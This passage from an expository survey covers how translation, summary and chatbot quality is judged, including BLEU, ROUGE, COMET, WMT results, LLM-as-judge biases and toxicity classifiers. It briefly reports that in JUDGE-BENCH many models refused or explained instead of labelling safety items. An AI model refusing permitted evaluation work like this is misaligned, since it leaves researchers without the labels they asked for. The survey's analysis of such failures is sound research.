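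Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned after the newspaper published the letters." Ignoring capitals and full stops, three possible translations score as follows:

| Translation | Correct? | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister resigned before the newspaper published the letters. | No | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 |
| The newspaper published the letters before the minister resigned. | Yes | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 |
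| The minister stepped down once the paper had printed the letters. | Yes | 5/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The good paraphrase in the last row scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. A common correction for single sentences, which replaces the zeros with small fractions, raises its score only to about 0.11. The other two translations get identical scores, although one reverses the order of events.

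Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, where scores of zero are rare. Many of these accidents also cancel out over a whole test set, unless one program paraphrases more than another or makes errors that word counts miss.

### The warnings about BLEU

Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn made this case in 2006, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In part, they based this on the number of ways a translation can be reordered without lowering its score. If you split a translation wherever two neighbouring words don't match a pair in the reference, you can put the pieces in any order. A translation of k words with b matching pairs has (k − b)! such orderings. The first translation in the table has nine words and six matching pairs,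 so it has 3! = 6 orderings, most of them nonsense. Longer sentences can have thousands of orderings, or far more.

In a 2005 American government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first, which people had helped produce, came sixth by BLEU. BLEU also badly underrated Systran, which used hand-written rules, relative to statistical programs.

Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that BLEU's high correlation with human ratings across many systems was unreliable evidence in its favor, because one very bad system can create a high correlation by itself. Suppose human raters give four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 32, 30, 31 and 29. The correlation is −0.8, so the metric ranks them almost backwards. Adding a terrible system that scores 50 with people and 10 on the metric raises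 the correlation to 0.98. Developers can identify the terrible system without a metric. They want to compare good systems with one another, and a high correlation produced this way doesn't show that the metric can do that.

These critics were right about BLEU for as long as it dominated the field, but they had little effect on practice. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) cites a 2021 survey in which more than 90% of 769 translation papers reported no human evaluation. In its own count of papers from the main 2025 language-processing conferences, 55 of 82 reported none. Translation researchers routinely used metrics long before anyone could show that the metrics matched human raters.

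The warnings concerned the counting of shared word sequences, however, and researchers could try something else.

### Metrics that learn from ratings

COMET is one of the best-known alternatives. Its 2022 version uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the machine's translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A further layer combines the three lists into a quality score. "Stepped down" and "resigned" get similar representations, so a paraphrase can score well without sharing the reference's words. Developers trained COMET on translations that people had rated, mostly for WMT contests between 2017 and 2019, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the human ratings.

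A related metric, CometKiwi, scores translations without a reference translation. Google's MetricX is also trained on human ratings, and its 2025 version is built on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, prompts a language model to score a translation against its source, without training on human ratings. Later versions prompt the model to list errors and their severity, much as translators do under MQM.

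BLEU needs a person to write a reference translation. Learned metrics such as COMET also need to be trained on thousands of human ratings of other translations. If the raters were careless or easily impressed, the metric will learn to predict their flawed ratings.

### Crowd workers, translators and metrics

Freitag and colleagues took the leading entries from the WMT 2020 machine translation contest, added human translations, and had several groups rate them all anonymously. Crowd workers used a scale from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and another six marked errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The original WMT ratings came from researchers and translators for English to German, and from crowd workers for Chinese to English.

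These are the ranks, out of ten, of the three human translations into German and the two machine systems that did best under MQM:

| Translation | WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
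| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |

Human P was a deliberate paraphrase. WMT's raters had put it last, below every machine, and the professionals put it above them all.

For Chinese to English, crowd workers hardly distinguished between the entries, giving them average scores from 4.83 to 5.11. The entry they rated highest was a machine system that ranked seventh under MQM. Professionals again ranked both human translations above the machine systems.

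Expertise seems to have mattered more than the form of the question, since professionals ranked human translations highest even with the plain 0–6 scale. Each segment also received three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd, which would have made the professional scores less noisy, but noise alone does not explain why WMT's raters placed a good human translation last. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had already undermined the claim of parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) by finding that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine work than non-experts did.

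Freitag and colleagues then used the MQM scores as the standard for judging both the other human ratings and the automatic metrics. Most of the automatic metrics entered in 2020 correlated better with MQM than WMT's own human ratings did, and metrics built on pretrained language models could outperform the crowd workers.

After this, whether translation quality needed human judgment depended on which humans were meant. The claim was already false for crowd workers rating good modern translations in these two language pairs, but it still stood for professional translators with time and context, partly because the professionals had defined what counted as a right answer. Some earlier research had measured metrics against ratings that were worse than the metrics, and so may have penalised the better metrics for being right.

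### People and metrics in one ranking

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Lorenzo Proietti, Stefano Perrella and Roberto Navigli ranked expert raters and metrics together. They took test sets that more than one group of people had rated, used one group's ratings as the standard, and scored the other groups and the metrics against it. The best metrics often ranked level with the human raters or above them.

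That looks like success by the definition of human parity used for essays and chatbots, but the paper advised caution and questioned whether the field could still measure improvements in metrics. The comparison has built-in problems. A rater who catches an error missing from the standard loses credit for it, as expected from the arithmetic on noisy raters. A learned metric may have been trained on earlier ratings made under the same protocol as the standard and learned its patterns, while the human rater being compared may have followed a different protocol. The test sets also come from WMT, whose data developers use to build and tune their metrics.

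Two comparisons from late 2026 show that results depend heavily on which people and texts are used. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent tested its model judge, TransRubric, against ten professional annotators with English degrees, who scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and Tencent used the average of the revised scores as the standard for comparison. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, ahead of seven of the ten annotators, even though the standard was based on the annotators' scores.

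However, the annotators averaged 54.7%, and tossing a coin would give about 50%, so they were easy to beat on this material. Tencent also reports that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, because ten scores for the same translation varied by about 3 points with TransRubric and 16 with the annotators. But this compares one judge run ten times with ten different people. A fair test would have one annotator score the same translation repeatedly.

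*Beyond Prompts* (2026) reached a different result using error marks from RATE, an annotation protocol from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) for translations close to human quality. A human expert picked the better of two translations 75.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% for GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge that marks errors. The expert also found 65% of the serious errors, while GEMBA-ESA found 39%. But the expert found fewer than half of all the errors in the standard annotation, so careful specialists disagree a good deal about what counts as an error.

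A metric can therefore match or beat human raters on one set of translations and do much worse than an expert on another. Proietti and colleagues were right not to conclude from rankings alone that metrics are as good as human raters.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

WMT scores metrics on how well they identify the better translation program overall (the system level) and how well they rate individual passages (the segment level). The system level is easier because errors average out. If a metric is typically wrong by 15 points on each passage, in random directions, its average over 400 passages will be off by only about 15/√400 = 0.75 points. Averaging does not remove a bias that consistently favours one program.

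Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025, judges based on large language models performed best at the system level. At the segment level, they did worse than three older methods that compare a translation with a reference: YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The organisers called this surprising and asked for more analysis. The choice of material may have contributed, because people rated only the half of the passages on which the programs' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Metrics were also much worse than people at locating errors, and special tests showed that they could give credit to fluent text unrelated to the source.

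The order changed at the segment level in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results for eight translation directions from the contest in October, including these:

| Evaluator | How it works | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted model judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Learned, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
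| chrF | Shared characters | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The segment column measures how well differences between a metric's scores track differences between human scores, and the system column measures how well the metric orders pairs of programs. In both, 1 is perfect. Prompted judges now lead by a wide margin on individual passages, without using a reference translation. The learned metrics from 2022 no longer perform well, probably because they were trained on ratings of much weaker translations. At the system level, a variant of BLEU still scores only about 0.04 below the best judge.

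The contests are not directly comparable, because WMT changed the languages, the rating protocol and the segment measure between them. It also changed the references, which professional translators wrote from scratch in 2025. WMT (2026) told entrants that any references for that year would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. The published figures also don't compare the metrics with a human rater, so they show that model judges have improved but not that they match human raters.

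The organisers do not use metrics to pick the winners. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which they released in August 2025, ranked the systems automatically but warned that human evaluation was "more reliable" and would replace the automatic ranking. Some translation programs generate many candidates and output the one that a quality metric scores highest. A ranking by similar metrics favours these programs whether or not their translations are better, much as e-rater favoured students who padded their essays.

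Metrics did have a smaller role in 2025, when automatic scores helped choose which programs' output people would rate. In 2026, WMT again used human annotations as the ground truth for testing metrics.

Better translations have also created a problem for metrics that rely on references. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations, and that metrics don't account for this. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference will give a machine translation a lower score for improving on that reference.

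*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that worked without a reference translation. It ranked human-edited machine translations almost at the top (average rank 1.3) and translations that people had written from scratch in the middle (13.3). The edited translations may have been better, since someone had revised them, but a judge that favored the style of machine translation would produce the same ranking. The paper left the choice between these explanations to the human raters.

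### Unfamiliar subjects and small languages

Developers build most translation metrics on WMT data, much of which is news. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested how metrics perform on other subjects. Earlier studies had changed the annotators or the translation programs along with the subject, so nobody could tell which change affected the results. Schmidt and colleagues used the same six programs for every subject, and the same annotators within each of three language pairs. They collected 18,800 annotations on news and two technical subjects.

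The metrics seemed robust at first, with agreement of up to 0.69 on individual segments. But that figure must be judged against how well people agree with one another, which varies by subject. Once the researchers accounted for variation among the annotators, much of the apparent robustness disappeared. On chemistry texts, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for people.

People may have agreed so well on chemistry because a mistranslated term there can be plainly wrong. The metrics fell furthest behind on technical text with fairly definite answers, whereas the usual argument for human judgment would predict that they do worst where taste matters most.

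Metrics are harder to assess in languages with little digital text, because evidence about the metrics is scarce too. Lavie and colleagues list poor correlation with human ratings in such languages among the main weaknesses of current metrics. This is partly because the tokeniser, which cuts a text into units before a model processes it, may handle an unfamiliar script badly or discard parts of it. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a paper titled *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes* and another on correcting COMET's bias between scripts.

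Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the contest would add translation from English into Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe entering a model judge for these languages without any annotated examples. Neither speaks Northern Sámi. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half by deleting words, inserting random ones, adding source text or changing the punctuation. They admit this was "nowhere near equivalent" to real test data. A judge that passes such a test can detect random damage, but real translation errors are often fluent and plausible.

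Tencent's results show how model judges can disagree when there are few human ratings to check them. *Hy-MT3* scores translations between Mandarin and five other languages or varieties of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, with both TransRubric and a version of GEMBA. TransRubric ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in its slower reasoning mode, first among the systems tested, while GEMBA ranked it tenth. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two models that supplied TransRubric's scores, which is a reason to doubt the higher ranking. Deciding which ranking is right would take competent readers of those languages.

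### Writing the criteria instead of the scores

Another approach still relies on human judgment but collects it only once. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) created the Last Translation Benchmark, which contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading translation systems handle badly. Contributors write a correct translation and one or more rules that any acceptable translation must satisfy, and another contributor who knows the languages reviews both. A model judge then checks new translations against the rules.

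In one English sentence, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech with a feminine word for nurses. A general model judge could easily miss this error, because a model that doesn't work out that the nurses are men when translating may not work it out when grading either. The contributor's rule is to reject any translation that uses the feminine word, which a judge can easily check.

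The rules cover only the difficulties that contributors thought of, so a translation can pass them and still be poor in other ways. Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark finds specific weaknesses and does not estimate how good a typical translation is. But the benchmark does not require a model judge to be as good as an expert translator, because the expert has already noticed what matters in the sentence and the judge only has to check whether the translation got it right.

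## Summaries and chatbot answers

Unlike a translator, a summariser must choose what to leave out, and two people may choose well but differently. Good chatbot replies to the same message can vary even more. Judging summaries and replies seemed to require people because a program could only compare a text with a reference answer, and a good text might have almost nothing in common with the reference.

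ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, became the standard metric for summaries all the same. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary, and ROUGE-2 is the share of its two-word sequences. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has l words, the reference r and the summary s, then in its balanced form

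ROUGE-L = 2l / (r + s)

Suppose an article reports that a bridge has closed, and the reference summary is "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks."

| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed the bridge after engineers found nothing. | No | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cracks in the bridge forced the council to shut it. | Yes | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
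| Drivers face a detour until repairs end in May. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false summary scores highest by a wide margin. The last summary scores zero because its writer chose another fact from the article, perhaps the one most readers wanted. Extra references help with summaries, but nobody could write enough of them to cover every sensible reply in a conversation.

### Metrics against people, 2016 to 2021

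*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a program's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but they have no words in common.

The researchers asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest. The volunteers rated five replies to each of 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical forum about the Ubuntu operating system. ROUGE's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.12 on Twitter and 0.05 on Ubuntu. The best metric on Twitter, a version of BLEU that stops at two-word sequences, reached 0.36. On Ubuntu, no metric did significantly better than chance. When the researchers randomly split the raters into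 two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

That last figure compares group averages, so it somewhat overstates how well individual raters agree. The median kappa between individual raters was about 0.55. Both figures are still far higher than the metric's correlation of 0.05.

Liu and colleagues hoped for a metric that learned from human ratings. They also considered that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them, in which case researchers would have to "always use human evaluations". Judging may well have been no easier than writing, but the conclusion was wrong because programs learned to write good replies.

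For summaries, the most thorough test came from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. They compared 14 metrics with expert ratings of 16 summarisation systems. Their measure, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of systems and subtracts the share that the metric and the experts order differently from the share they order alike. A selection of the results:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
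|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

A tau of 0.25 means that ROUGE-1 ranked about 62% of pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, compared with 50% for guessing. Length alone predicted consistency better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore did. With only 16 systems, a useless metric would often get a tau of about 0.18 in either direction by chance, so the ranking of the metrics is uncertain. Their general weakness on coherence is harder to attribute to chance.

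The reference summaries were poor too. The experts rated their coherence 3.26 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for a baseline that copies the opening of the article. Some references contained links and click-bait from the news site, so ROUGE gave higher scores to summaries that resembled text the experts disliked.

The experts didn't agree much at first either. Their alpha was 0.41, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and it rose to 0.71 only after they reviewed their disagreements. In 2021 there was good evidence that summaries and replies needed human raters, but it mostly showed that the metrics were bad.

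### How a model judge works

A model judge needs no reference text. In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scores a summary by filling in a form. The instruction describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model first writes its own list of steps: find the article's main points, check that the summary covers them in a logical order, and give a score. The researchers then add those steps, the article and the summary to the instruction, and the model enters a number.

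Models tend to answer in whole numbers and to favour one of them, which produces many ties. G-Eval therefore averages over the scores that the model might have given, weighting each score s by its probability p(s):

score = Σ p(s) · s

OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's probabilities, so the researchers asked for each score 20 times and averaged the answers. If GPT-4 gave a summary a score of 3 in 12 answers, 4 in six and 2 in two, the summary would get 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2.

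On SummEval, G-Eval's scores for individual summaries had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the experts' ratings, against 0.165 for ROUGE-L. Removing the self-written steps lowered the figure only to 0.500. The choice of model mattered more, as G-Eval reached only 0.401 with GPT-3.5. UniEval, a 2022 evaluator built on a much smaller model, had already reached 0.474, so the old claim was weakening before GPT-4 appeared. Liu and colleagues did not report how well a single expert would have done on the same measure, so their result shows that GPT-4 beat the metrics but not whether it matched people.

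In the other common design, the judge picks the better of two answers, as in comparative judgement of essays, but may also declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues used it for MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions in eight categories. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered, GPT-4 compared all the pairs, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes.

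On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, which were about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers also counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so the 85% excludes those inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when two chatbots were well matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the weak chatbots in the set raised the average.

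When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning. Voters called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. These results might mean that the reasoning included something the voters had missed, or only that it was persuasive.

Liu and colleagues posted G-Eval on 29 March 2023, and the MT-Bench paper followed in June. The claim that evaluation requires human judgment had good support in 2021 but had largely lost it by 2023, at least for ordinary chat answers. It kept some support because models still fell short on MT-Bench when measured by chance-corrected agreement and by the alternative annotator test. The evidence that models matched human judges was weaker for summaries.

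### Who is right about the facts

Long factual answers allow a better test, because their claims can be true or false whatever the raters think. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested model judges on pairs of long answers where the better one was known. It found that adding a fact-checking tool improved every judge, and that judges with the tool picked the better answer more often than human annotators did. Wei and colleagues had reported in 2024 that their automatic fact-checker sometimes outperformed non-experts. One likely reason people did worse is that an assertive tone can skew their sense of how many errors an answer contains.

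GPT-4o without the tool improved from 63% to 78% when the researchers changed its prompt and the way they read its answers. A human annotator with the same tools and more time might also improve, so the result is mainly evidence about hurried or non-expert checking.

When models disagree with people, the models are often wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed such disagreements in a task that involved labelling arguments rather than checking facts. The annotators were wrong in 13 of 31 cases involving GPT-4o and 10 of 35 involving o3-mini. Most of the other cases were the model's mistakes.

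Reviewers who re-examine labels may lean towards the model if they see only its side of the argument, as some of the MT-Bench voters did. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), two people reviewed each disputed fact-check with the model's reasoning in front of them. If both found the reasoning correct and beyond debate, the researchers counted the dataset's label as wrong. If both found it plainly incorrect, they counted a model failure, and they classed the remaining disputes as ambiguous. After a further round of checking, they revised 65 annotations out of 106 cases.

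Some disagreements are about the criterion, so fact-checking would not settle them. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash matched one annotator on 90% of claims and another on 95%, while the two annotators agreed on 88% of the claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to a stricter reading of what counts as overstated.

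### Twenty tasks instead of one

Success on chat answers did not carry over to everything else. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and ran 11 models on it. Where possible they gave the models the same instructions that the human raters had received. These are some of GPT-4o's results, as kappa for categories and rank correlation for scores:

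| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Quality of dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

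The human figure is one rater's agreement with the combined verdict of all the raters. That verdict includes the rater's own vote, which makes the figure slightly too high. GPT-4o still scored above it on recipes, but fell far below it on dialogue.

The worst results were on safety and toxicity. Many models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a label, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one. Random verdicts pull a kappa towards zero, so they can't explain a clearly negative figure. But the human raters also agreed poorly with each other on these conversations.

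All the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts on scored items. They also did better on human-written text than on machine-generated text, although researchers mostly use model judges to grade machine-generated text. Results also depend on the exact set-up. G-Eval, which used a different prompt and a partly different set of questions, had reported a correlation of 0.59 for GPT-4 on Topical-Chat.

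Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a model judge against human labels for each new task before relying on it. Chehbouni and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that adoption of model judges came before validation. They identified four assumptions behind the use of these judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale up, and save money. Against the second, they cited evidence that models depart from the prompt's definition of a criterion and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. They added that when human raters work from vague instructions, a judge's correlation with them can look better than it should.

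JUDGE-BENCH supports their complaint that researchers validate a judge on one task and use it on another. Their objection to the human ratings applies equally to going back to human raters, which they don't recommend. They want clearer definitions and stricter testing for both judges and human raters.

### Order, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues measured three biases in the first model judges. To test whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, they showed each judge two similar answers by the same chatbot, then showed them again in reverse order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test, because people could not always tell the answers apart either.

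"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether language models favor longer answers when they act as judges. It took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one by putting a reworded copy of the list in front of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but the researchers thought the data too limited to settle the matter. In G-Eval, GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even where people had preferred the human summary. Those people barely agreed with one another, though (an alpha of 0.07), so their preferences were close to noise. A judge may also rate its own text highly because the text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge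 Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, and a simple comparison can't distinguish this from bias.

A fourth fault was that a wrong answer could mislead the judge. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve. It failed in only 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own solution and then used that solution as a reference.

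Order bias is the simplest to fix. The tester runs each comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the verdicts match, which doubles the number of comparisons. Large studies can randomise the order instead, so that the errors cancel out. To correct for length bias, testers estimate how much extra words raise a score and subtract that amount, although *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the bias persistent. The same paper suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence.

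### Current judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench the judges matched people on 79% to 85% of pairs, no better than GPT-4 in 2023, with a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. (The percentages exclude pairs that people called a tie and the kappa probably includes them, which would explain part of the gap.) Judges have nevertheless improved a lot. *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and a judge based on GPT-4o got only 57% of them right. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. MT-Bench results barely reflect that progress, presumably because the benchmark's human votes are too inconsistent for any judge to match them much better.

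Smaller studies also report parity. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.52 on whether chatbots stand by a claim when a user disagrees, and two human coders agreed at 0.54. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 between its judges and the human majority, and 0.56 among the humans. But that sample was 30 responses, and a majority is easier to agree with than an individual.

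The order bias has shrunk greatly in the best models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the question with the order unchanged. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. Norman and colleagues found more variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while GPT-5.4 was 8 points away from an even split and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19 points away. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts each time it repeated the test, so a judge can be very consistent and still be biased.

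Studies disagree about whether an answer's length affects a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two in any of their judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 models they tested marked a good answer down for padding, the reverse of the earlier tendency to reward it. This may not be a bias, since a careful human reader might do the same. An emotional tone or an invented citation still changed verdicts about as much as in 2024.

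Neither of those two large studies measured self-preference. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) measured it in judges that handle both images and text, and found it alongside the order and length biases. Self-preference is the least well measured of the three biases, and the one that matters most when a company uses its own model to grade its own model.

The order problem returns with cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. Using a typical 2026 language model as the judge costs 37 times as much. All eight decision models had an order bias, which changed up to 24 verdicts in 100. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

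Using a jury of models from different companies can reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. If they always erred on the same items, it would be right only 80% of the time, and all three would agree on every wrong verdict.

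## Toxic speech and content moderation

In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o did worst at judging whether chatbot conversations were safe. Social media companies need similar judgments about millions of posts a day, and for years they have paid people to make them. A content moderator compares a post with the platform's rules and leaves it up or takes it down. A mistake can remove a post that broke no rule or leave a threat online.

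### A forecast to the Senate

On 10 April 2018 Senator John Thune asked Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), how the company would tell hate speech from legitimate political argument. Zuckerberg replied that hate speech was one of the hardest problems for AI, because it depends on nuances of language and most Facebook users don't write in English. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he was optimistic that in five to ten years AI tools would grasp some of those nuances and flag posts more accurately.

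The forecast's deadline therefore falls between April 2023 and April 2028. The forecast is modest as worded, since a flag only brings a post to someone's attention. Elsewhere in the hearing, Zuckerberg went further and called AI the scalable way to "identify and root out most of this harmful content".

Several researchers thought this was too hopeful. James Grimmelmann and Robyn Caplan criticized it in a Washington Post report that NDTV republished. Bart Selman, Tarleton Gillespie and Mark Riedl objected in BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook Will Never Fully Solve Its Problems With AI*. Douek (2018), a legal scholar, also objected in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan*.

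| Critic | Objection | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Selman, AI researcher | Machines would need ethical reasoning that was at least 20 to 30 years away | Accuracy |
| Gillespie, who studies platforms | New forms of abuse keep appearing, so platforms will always need people to recognise them | Accuracy |
| Grimmelmann, law professor | AI is very far from understanding social context | Accuracy |
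| Grimmelmann | AI hides value judgments and gives Zuckerberg something else to blame | Validity and authority |
| Caplan, policy researcher | AI can't understand context, and it is desirable for people to decide it because the categories are vague | Accuracy and authority |
| Riedl, AI researcher | Algorithms make mistakes, so users need some recourse | Authority |
| Douek | Automatic removal hides what a platform censors | Authority |
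| Douek | The majority's values may decide what counts as hate, and any definition is a value judgment | Validity |

Douek's objections are the most durable because she assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would learn to understand nuance. She argued that if software removes a post before anyone sees it, nobody outside the company can dispute the decision or learn what the company allows. In her example from Sri Lanka, a small group of Sinhala-speaking moderators had removed anti-Muslim posts, leaving the public unsure what was gone. Secrecy is therefore a fault of human moderation too, but Douek argued that software would leave even less evidence of what was removed.

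Zuckerberg's evidence for his optimism was that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material that Facebook took down, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Because that figure covers only material Facebook removed, it could still have been 99% if Facebook had found only half of the terrorist material on the site.

### Classifiers and dialect

The standard tool in 2018 was the toxicity classifier. People label a large set of comments, a model learns to predict their labels from the text, and the platform acts on comments that score above a threshold it chooses. The best known classifier is Perspective, which Google's sister company Jigsaw launched in 2017 and is now retiring. It scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, from 0 to 1.

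A model trained to detect toxic comments can make systematic errors even when its training labels are accurate. If most of the training comments that contain the word "gay" are insults, the model learns to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity, and it will give a worse score to a comment in which a man mentions that he is gay. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reviews studies that found this error with names for groups of people, with African American English, and with slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed for its own use.

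Classifiers also learned some of their mistakes from the people who labeled their training data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive.

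### Whose label is correct

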